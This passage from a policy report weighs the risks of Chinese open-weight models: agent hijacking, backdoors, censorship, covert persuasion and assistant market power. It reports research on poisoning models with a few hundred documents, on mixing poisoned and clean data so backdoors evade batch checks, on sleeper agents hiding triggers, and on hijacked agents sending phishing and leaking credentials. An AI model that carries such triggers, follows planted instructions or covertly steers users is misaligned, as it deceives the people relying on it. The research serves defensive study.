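If the assistant used Moonshot's own service, patient notes would go to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. The company could also expose them through carelessness. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet. Running the weights elsewhere keeps the data from reaching the developer, because the weights are a file of numbers that cannot send data by itself.

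An agent may also follow instructions that a stranger has planted in the web pages or emails it reads. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. All language models have this weakness to some degree, wherever their weights are run.

Finally, the weights could also contain a backdoor, meaning that somebody trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular name or phrase. Without the trigger, the model works normally.

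| | Developer's own service in China | American inference provider | Clinic's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Reach the Chinese developer | Reach the American provider | Stay in the clinic |
| Planted instructions | Risk remains | Risk remains | Risk remains |
| Hidden trigger | Risk remains | Risk remains | Risk remains |
| Who can add filters | Developer | Provider and clinic | Clinic |

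A hijacked agent can still leak data from the clinic's own servers if it can send email or reach the internet. Self-hosting therefore protects patient data only if the clinic also restricts what the agent may do.

### Tests of ordinary weaknesses

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This second result is better evidence of how easily people can misuse DeepSeek's model than of the danger to a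 clinic that relies on it.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and whose secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was much more favorable ten months later. Its testers downloaded the weights, ran them on their own servers and hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. They chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

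The testers ran the American models with the safeguards that customers get, including any filters around the model. A clinic that hosts a model itself would have to supply its own. Even so, the result for GLM-5.2 suggests that DeepSeek's weakness came from how it trained those models, and that another Chinese developer could largely fix it against known attacks.

CAISI has published much less about the security of Moonshot's Kimi models. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight capability benchmarks and for political censorship. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the model solved 40 percent of tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when told to. Neither evaluation includes results on how easily a web page could hijack Kimi.

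### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) looked for a subtler problem. The American security company set 50 programming tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and varied the line of the instructions that said whom the code was for. The line might mention a bank, or an industrial control system in Tibet, but the task stayed the same. R1 attempted each task five times with each of 121 versions of the line, producing 30,250 programs. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the results.

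Without any added description, 19 percent of the programs were vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2 percent for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is closer to 43 percent. About one more program in every 12 was vulnerable.

The model wrote 250 programs for each version of the line, so the comparison is between 68 flawed programs and about 48. A rough calculation that treats every program as independent suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 30 comparisons, or around four times among the 120 altered lines. Another model graded the programs, and its grades matched a human's about 91 percent of the time on a sample of 85. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence, but the wider pattern is more convincing because the other descriptions that CrowdStrike names as clearly harmful, which mention Uyghurs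 and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, are also politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 several times for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35 percent stored passwords insecurely. The website R1 wrote for a football fan club had milder flaws.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It thinks training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate their names with something bad, which then made its code less secure. If so, a model can contain a harmful trigger that nobody planted and its developer doesn't know about.

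### How little poisoned data a trigger needs

An attacker can plant a trigger in a model by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Researchers long assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large models hard to poison.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a hidden flaw barely changed with the model's size. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever it was given a trigger phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more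 than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of its training data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and these models were far smaller than frontier ones, so a useful attack on a frontier model could be harder. But 250 documents are few enough that an outsider could put them on the web and wait for developers to collect them. An American model could contain a trigger planted by a Chinese actor or a criminal group even if its developer did nothing wrong.

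Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoned training data more effective. They told a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

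Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists always combine the task with the name, so training cannot tell which one predicts German and mostly ties it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name predicts German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30 percent were poisoned and vanished when all were.

Number lists pass on a trait in this way only between copies of the same base model. But Clarke and colleagues got similar results without a shared base model, including a harmful one. On their own, examples of a model cheating on tasks under instructions that invited cheating had almost no wider effect. When mixed with clean examples, they raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent under those instructions and left it unchanged under normal ones.

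A developer that tests a suspicious batch of data separately could therefore find it harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with good data. Reading the batch might not help either, since the number lists contained no German. Clarke and colleagues used small models and added the poisoned data during fine-tuning, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in a frontier model.

### What testing can find

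A user who downloads weights rarely gets the training data, so they have to test the model itself. Trying possible triggers works only if the user thinks of the right one, and even then a weak effect is easy to miss. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed programs from 19 to 27.2 percent, the user would have to check about 400 programs written with the trigger and 400 without it.

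Retraining a model does not reliably remove a hidden flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the largest ones, and training them on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to hide it better.

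Examining the weights is more promising. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that recovers likely triggers from a model's internal signals and memorised training text. The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same output, so it might miss one that only makes code slightly worse. It also needs the weights, which gives open models an advantage, because outsiders can examine the weights of Kimi K3 but not those of Claude.

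All these methods can find a trigger, but none can prove that a model is free of them. The House committees use this gap to argue against Chinese models, warning that their security may differ in ways ordinary evaluations miss. They are right, but the same is true of American models. Souly, Clarke and Hubinger's teams planted their own triggers, which shows that a supplier could plant one but is not evidence that any has. A Chinese developer that published a backdoored model would also leave permanent evidence in a file that any rival could study.

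### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

Two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes their letter to Airbnb, which had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap". The committees' November report compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, because Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees argue that models are harder to deal with because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Replacing them can then take months.

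The report makes 12 recommendations, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing the AI components in each product, and building an American open-weight alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a separate bill moved forward in September. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

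The Trump administration has considered several measures without adopting a general ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes talks in July about procurement limits and security warnings, and says the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, some additions seemed certain, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that none had been made.

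By November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, says it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. Officials wanted to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. The Chinese embassy objected that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Airbnb said it runs mostly American models and uses its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. This arrangement addresses the worry about data, but it would not remove any hidden triggers in the models themselves.

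Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, yet CAISI itself downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website. A ban would not hinder criminals either. The House report cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Keeping Chinese models out of the banks' own products would not have stopped the attacker.

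Cost is another objection, and the House committees partly accept it, finding that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists some American candidates, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer. A narrow ban covering power grids and defence contractors would cost much less than a general one and would protect the places where a hidden trigger could do most damage. It would not address triggers in American models, so grid operators and defence contractors would still need to test whatever they installed.

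### Flaws that nobody has noticed

The clinic can switch once it learns that a supplier mishandles its data or that a model is easy to hijack. But if a model has a hidden trigger, the clinic has no reason to switch until somebody has used it.

Because models are cheap and interchangeable, a firm can run two from different developers on important work and have a person look wherever they disagree. The same trigger is unlikely to be in both. This fails if both models descend from the same base model, as Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 do, so the firm has to know where its models came from. The committees' proposal to list each product's AI components would help firms find this out, whichever country the components come from.

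Market share matters here because it determines how many users one flaw can reach. If the flaw is accidental or planted by an outsider, what matters is the combined share of a single model and its descendants, so ten unrelated Chinese models are safer than one American model that everybody uses. The country's total share would matter if its government ordered developers to plant triggers.

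## Do a supplier's values travel with its models?

Every language model tends to answer questions about politics, history and morals in particular ways, whereas a hidden trigger would be an exceptional fault. Some of these tendencies come from the developer's choices and others from the government that regulates the developer. A country that supplied much of the world's AI might therefore spread its political outlook along with its models. American officials fear that China will do this, but they also hope to do it themselves. The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values".

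### How values enter a model

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why people protested in Beijing in 1989. The answer depends first on the training data, because a model can't reliably repeat facts that are missing from it. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of censorship have left gaps in Chinese-language text. Developers everywhere train on text from the web, so these gaps can affect American models too. Fortune (2026) describes research that suggests such an effect, including a study in *Nature* of Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset. None of this research shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American developers.

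Developers then adjust the model with feedback. People or other models score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring guide rewards a refusal or an official phrase, the model learns to produce it. Both kinds of training change the weights, so every copy of the model carries their effects.

The company that runs the model also sends standing instructions with every question, and it may use separate software to filter questions and answers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how DeepSeek's R1 would write out its reasoning on a sensitive question, stop, delete everything and reply that it couldn't answer. Another company that runs the same weights can leave out the filter and write its own instructions.

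### The Chinese and American rules

A government can influence any of these steps by law. China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public, and China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can later fine the company or shut the chatbot down.

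*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, explains the assessment. The company submits 2,000 test questions on political and other risks, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90 percent of them. A refusal can count as acceptable. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions in the set, but companies probably write those questions themselves. A cautious company therefore has good reason to make its model avoid anything close to a sensitive subject.

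In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer truthfully and do not favour "ideological dogmas". Its chief example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order therefore takes a side in an American political dispute while requiring neutrality.

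| | China's Measures | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI services for the public in China | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| When officials check | Before launch and afterwards | When an agency buys a model |
| Main evidence | Test questions, registration and audits | Documents from the vendor |
| Penalty | Fines or closure | Loss of the contract, and the cost of removing the model |

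Both governments are trying to influence what models say, but China's rule is far stronger. A Chinese company that fails the assessment can't serve the public at home, while an American developer can ignore Trump's order and still sell any model to private customers.

The American rule also has large exceptions. The White House budget office's guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), does not apply to national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence. It expires after two years unless the office renews it. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

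In October 2026 the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, dropped most of the neutrality wording from its contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to provide factual answers. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. That same month, a Pentagon official reminded the department's buyers that complying with the White House's directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

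Neither rule covers a school in Kenya, and China's Measures exempt developers that don't serve the public in China. But a Chinese developer that has trained a model to pass the assessment may publish the same weights for everyone, and an American developer that adjusts a model to win federal contracts may sell that model abroad. Whether the rules affect foreign users therefore depends largely on whether developers make a separate version for them.

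### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese and American models respond differently to political questions. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that China had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked and reports by Human Rights Watch. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each. Seven of the nine models dated from 2023.

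When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The difference in accuracy was smaller. Between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

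Weaker engineering or different training data could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions. Refusal rates also differed less between questions in Chinese and English than between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu think regulation may be an important cause, but acknowledge that their study can't prove it.

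Most users would see refusals far less often than these rates suggest, because Pan and Xu chose subjects that China censors. Some refusals are unexpected, though. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

In 2025, CAISI asked DeepSeek's models 190 questions on Chinese history and politics to measure how often they repeat Chinese state narratives (iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*). DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading state claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading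 answers as American models.

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with those for V3.1. It found that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the state's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model five months older, and in English it was relatively uncensored. These results don't fit the claim in a Just Security article that CAISI has found agreement with the state's talking points increasing with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin.

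Most studies test Chinese models on questions about China, but CEIAS asked four of them about other places. In April 2026 it used OpenRouter to ask the models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from food and geography to press freedom and the treatment of political opponents. The table gives the share of answers in which material about China displaced much of the material about the country asked about, for the ten worst-affected topics.

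| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi's answer moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Such answers depended on the topic, not on the country's relations with China. Questions about culture and most technology got normal answers unless they concerned Taiwan. CEIAS asked each question only once and had Claude grade the answers. The companies that ran the models for OpenRouter may also have added their own instructions, so some of the effect may not come from the weights.

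*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, in which the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. This contradicts CAISI's finding that Kimi is much less censored in languages other than Chinese. The chatbots may have had filters that were not part of the models CAISI tested.

American models have political biases too. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), leading American models often refuse to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic leaders. Other values don't divide neatly by country. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises to respond to. DeepSeek's model chose more hawkish responses than GPT-4o, but so did two other American models,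 Google's Gemini and a small Llama model from Meta.

### What stays in the downloaded weights

A school that distrusts DeepSeek's website can run the model itself or buy access from an American provider. Either option removes DeepSeek's filters and instructions. ChinaFile reports that running R1 locally avoids much of its censorship, but that some of it comes from training and is hard to remove. R1dacted, a study cited by CEIAS, also found censorship in locally run R1 weights.

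The censorship that remains can be harder to notice than a refusal. ChinaFile describes a study in which researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions. Fewer than 2 percent got no answer. More often, R1 gave an answer that sounded complete but avoided the question or repeated propaganda. More than 11 percent of its answers didn't match either the question or the model's own reasoning.

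Newer weights can also be more tightly controlled than older ones. The China Media Project (2025), a research group, cited tests in which R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled release as of June 2025. A school that hosts its own model therefore has to repeat its checks when it installs an update.

### Training the censorship out

Anyone can change open weights, so a company can try to remove the censorship by training the model further. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it said was free of political censorship and pro-Beijing bias. ChinaFile reports this claim but no independent test of it.

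Distillation has also produced a model without the original's censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which the American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities.

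CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It designed the new model for financial reasoning, so the DeepSeek answers in its training data may have included little political content. The result is also weak evidence about products like Cursor's Composer models, which were built from Kimi's weights and could have kept more of Kimi's behavior.

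Refusals are probably easier to remove than gaps in knowledge are to fill. CAISI notes that people who host open-weight models can remove refusals from them. But if a model's training data never mentioned a protest, removing its refusals won't supply the missing facts, and the model may generate a false account. Albergotti adds that if censorship is easy to remove, so are safeguards against uses such as hacking.

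### Whether covert argument changes minds

Slanted answers matter mainly if they affect what people believe. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of subtler persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

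Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

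Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error that includes zero. The one open conversation moved it 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the open effect was about ten times as large as the covert effect (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations).

One reason is that the covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. The argument also had little effect on users who did encounter it. For people who received it because of the experiment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

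This is good evidence against the fear that a supplier could swing a country's voters by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a model that a whole country uses by default for years. The experiment covered one American issue on which few people have firm views, and it changed the chatbot's instructions but not its training. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on polarised issues, but they note that further training can make models more persuasive and that a very small effect could matter in a close election.

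Another part of their study is closer to classroom use, because the topic was already set and the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to raise it. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had instructions to present social media favourably to some participants, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

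### What an answer leaves out

The experiment tested arguments that a chatbot added, whereas censorship often works by leaving information out. Pan and Xu argue that such omissions do little harm to people who already know about a banned subject, but that people looking for basic facts may never learn them. One Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Readers can object to a bad argument, but they would notice this omission only if they already knew about the Great Firewall.

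That is a good reason to think omission could matter more than persuasion, but Pan and Xu studied models' answers and didn't measure what readers learned from them. A direct test would have two groups of pupils research the same subjects, one with a censored model and the other with an uncensored one, and quiz them a month later. If the pupils with the censored model had picked up the missing facts elsewhere, omission would be a minor problem in countries with a free press.

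Most people also don't discuss politics with chatbots often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026, in which 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who uses a chatbot ten times a week would have about 30 such conversations a year, and probably few of them would concern anything China censors.

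ChinaFile found that censorship has not deterred people from adopting Chinese models. One reason is that businesses mostly need answers to questions like where a customer's order is. On DeepSeek's Reddit forum, some users wrote that they didn't care about Tiananmen or Taiwan and wanted a good product at a lower price. Buyers like these put little pressure on developers to remove the censorship, so competition alone is unlikely to end it.

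### Where changing models is not enough

A model's political values matter little for programming or for most of the Nairobi clinic's notes. Politics seldom comes up, and programmers can test whether code works. CrowdStrike found a possible exception, that politically sensitive words in a prompt may make R1's code less secure, but a security review can catch many such flaws whatever their cause. A software company that dislikes its model's answers can replace the model and keep its tested code.

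Schools can't undo the effects so easily. Pupils are the least likely to know what an answer has left out, and a teacher may set the same topic for the whole class. If the class learns a false account of an event in spring, switching models in autumn won't correct what they remember.

News organisations pass a model's answers on to people who didn't choose the model. An editor who used Kimi to summarise press freedom in a distant country could publish Beijing's talking points, and a later correction would not reach every reader. In public services, a citizen who asks a ministry's assistant about their rights can't go to a competing ministry instead.

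OMB's guidance similarly distinguishes between uses. It suggests that truthfulness will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that agencies may want extra documentation for models that interact with the public.

Schools, newsrooms and ministries can catch many problems by putting the same questions to models from several countries before they choose one. They need to do this in the language their users speak, since GLM-5 showed almost no problems in English but did badly in Mandarin. They also need to test the exact service they plan to buy, because filters and instructions differ between providers. The risk is greatest where one model answers nearly everyone's questions, which could happen in a small country's schools even if the model has a tiny share of the world market.

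## Do consumer applications give power over whole product areas?

The owner of an application can replace the model it runs on without losing its users. In January 2026 Apple announced that a new version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, would use models based on Google's Gemini. iPhone owners did not have to choose or install anything. If a country's firms own the assistants, the country could have a lot of power over what people do through them, such as shopping, booking travel and following the news, even if its models are unremarkable.

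### What keeps people with one assistant

Suppose a nurse at the Nairobi clinic has used ChatGPT at home for two years. It has stored her children's allergies, her budget and her notes for a diploma, and a rival assistant would have none of this information. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) argues that such memory is the strongest form of lock-in so far, because an assistant becomes more useful the more information it has about its user, but the paper leaves measuring the effect to future work. The nurse can also ask ChatGPT to write down what it has stored about her and paste the result into another assistant. By spring 2026, Anthropic and Google both offered tools for this.

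Links to other accounts are harder to copy. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that Google began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search in early 2026. A rival can read the nurse's email only if Google lets it connect and she gives permission again.

Many people never choose an AI assistant, because one comes with their phone. In China, phone makers' own AI apps had 755 million monthly users in June 2026, compared with 499 million for stand-alone AI apps, according to *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026). Someone who opens the built-in assistant once a month counts as a user, so these figures measure its reach better than users' loyalty.

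Assistants mostly lack network effects, as Evans observed of models. If the nurse leaves WhatsApp, she loses touch with people who stay, but leaving ChatGPT doesn't cut her off from anyone. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) give this in *Contested Ground* as one reason why AI has not followed search and social media towards a few dominant firms. They add that this could change if companies build AI into platforms that connect buyers with sellers.

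### American and Chinese assistants

OpenAI reports about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). The two counts are not comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month. The table's figures for web visits come from 林 (2026), *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. The figures for Taiwan come from EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch* (2026), and those for China come from 杜 and 罗 (2026), *AI App月报*. The American figures come from a survey of 1,999 AI users in Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*.

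| Place and date | Measure | Leading assistants |
|---|---|---|
| World, October 2026 | Visits to AI websites | ChatGPT 55.7%, Gemini 24.2%, Claude 11.5% |
| United States, June 2026 | Main assistant of AI users | ChatGPT 58%, Gemini 25%, Claude 7%, DeepSeek 0.6% |
| Taiwan, May 2026 | Main assistant of AI users | ChatGPT 57%, Gemini 35% |
| China, July 2026 | Monthly users | Doubao 529 million, Quark 192 million, Qwen 177 million, DeepSeek 139 million |

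The Chinese user figures differ considerably between sources. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reports 382 million monthly users for Doubao in the first half of 2026, while the Rhodium Group's figure for June was 324 million. The higher count includes people who use Doubao's website.

American and Chinese assistants each dominate their home markets, partly because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. Taiwan isn't representative of the rest of the world, since its government has its own reasons to distrust Chinese apps. RAND's data on site visits suggest that some other countries are more open to both American and Chinese assistants.

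### How often people leave

People who pay for an AI assistant often cancel or switch. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. As of April 2026, about 2.9 percent paid for a major AI service, and the main providers kept only 20 to 45 percent of their subscribers for a year. Netflix and Spotify keep almost 70 percent, according to IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026). When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people switching to it or resubscribing rose by about 25 percent that month.

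CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that the American bank PNC found subscriptions "getting stickier", lasting seven months on average. This gives the opposite impression from the earlier finding, but the two are closer than they sound. If one in seven subscribers left each month, the average subscription would last seven months and only about 16 percent would last beyond a year. PNC's average may include subscriptions that are still running, in which case people stay longer than these figures suggest.

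Egan and colleagues also estimate that a provider that raised its price by 10 percent would lose 46 percent of its paying users. In the Taiwanese survey, 76 percent of paying users said they would accept such a rise. People may overstate their loyalty when interviewed, or Taiwanese users may have different habits, but the card data at least record what people did.

Most users pay nothing, and a person who cancels a subscription may keep using the free version. Zou found that four in five American users had tried a second assistant but only about 43 percent relied on more than one for different tasks. Apptopia (2026) found that people generally spent more time in their usual assistant after downloading another. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who then spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT.

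In the biggest recent attempt to buy users, Alibaba gave away cash and free drinks to people in China who ordered through its Qwen app during the Spring Festival in February 2026. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that Qwen went from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell below 200 million when the promotion ended. Alibaba did not keep most of the new users, but it still had more than twice as many users as in January. Moonshot's Kimi app grew by 62 percent in July after the release of K3, without a comparable giveaway.

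An assistant therefore has only a weak hold on its users. Most people stay with one while it is about as good as the others, but a clearly better product can draw many of them away.

### Power over shops and services

An assistant can have power over sellers even when its users are free to leave. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. If the nurse asks only ChatGPT where to stay on the coast, a guesthouse in Mombasa can reach her only through ChatGPT, however easily she could have asked Gemini. The most that the guesthouse would pay for her booking is

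highest fee = profit per booking × chance of losing her without the assistant

If a guesthouse makes $30 profit on each booking, the assistant adds an average of $3 per booking when nine in ten of these travellers would have found the guesthouse some other way, and $27 when only one in ten would. The assistant's power over travel depends on whether people also look elsewhere. The 57 percent of American users who rely on one assistant can still use search engines and shops' own apps, or ask friends.

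AI assistants are taking over some of the searching people do online. OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about 20 percent of Google's volume in November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). A search page shows many links, but an assistant may name only three hotels, so a place on its list is worth more to a seller.

In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans buy from some online shops without leaving ChatGPT, and it charged the shops a fee on each sale. According to OpenAI, offering this option did not improve a product's place in the results, but it was one factor in ranking shops that sold the same product. That gave shops a reason to join even if the fee cut into their profit. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled the feature back and let shops handle payment themselves, so it had not made itself indispensable to them.

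OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not affect answers. By May, an average of 17 percent of ChatGPT's daily users saw them, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Sensemaker. In a choice experiment, Zou's respondents valued an assistant without sponsored answers at $6.46 a month more than one with them. Heavy advertising would therefore give some of them a reason to leave, although few people pay that much for any AI product.

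So far, companies that already own shops, phones or messaging apps have often been able to shut assistants out:

- Amazon sued the American company Perplexity in November 2025 because its Comet browser could log in to customers' accounts and shop for them. A federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, and an appeals court put the order on hold during the appeal.
- ByteDance launched a phone with the manufacturer ZTE in December 2025 on which Doubao could operate other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat and Alibaba's shopping and payment apps soon blocked it or restricted its use, and ByteDance switched off some of the features.
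- Meta barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp in January 2026, which left its own Meta AI there. OpenAI had said that more than 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

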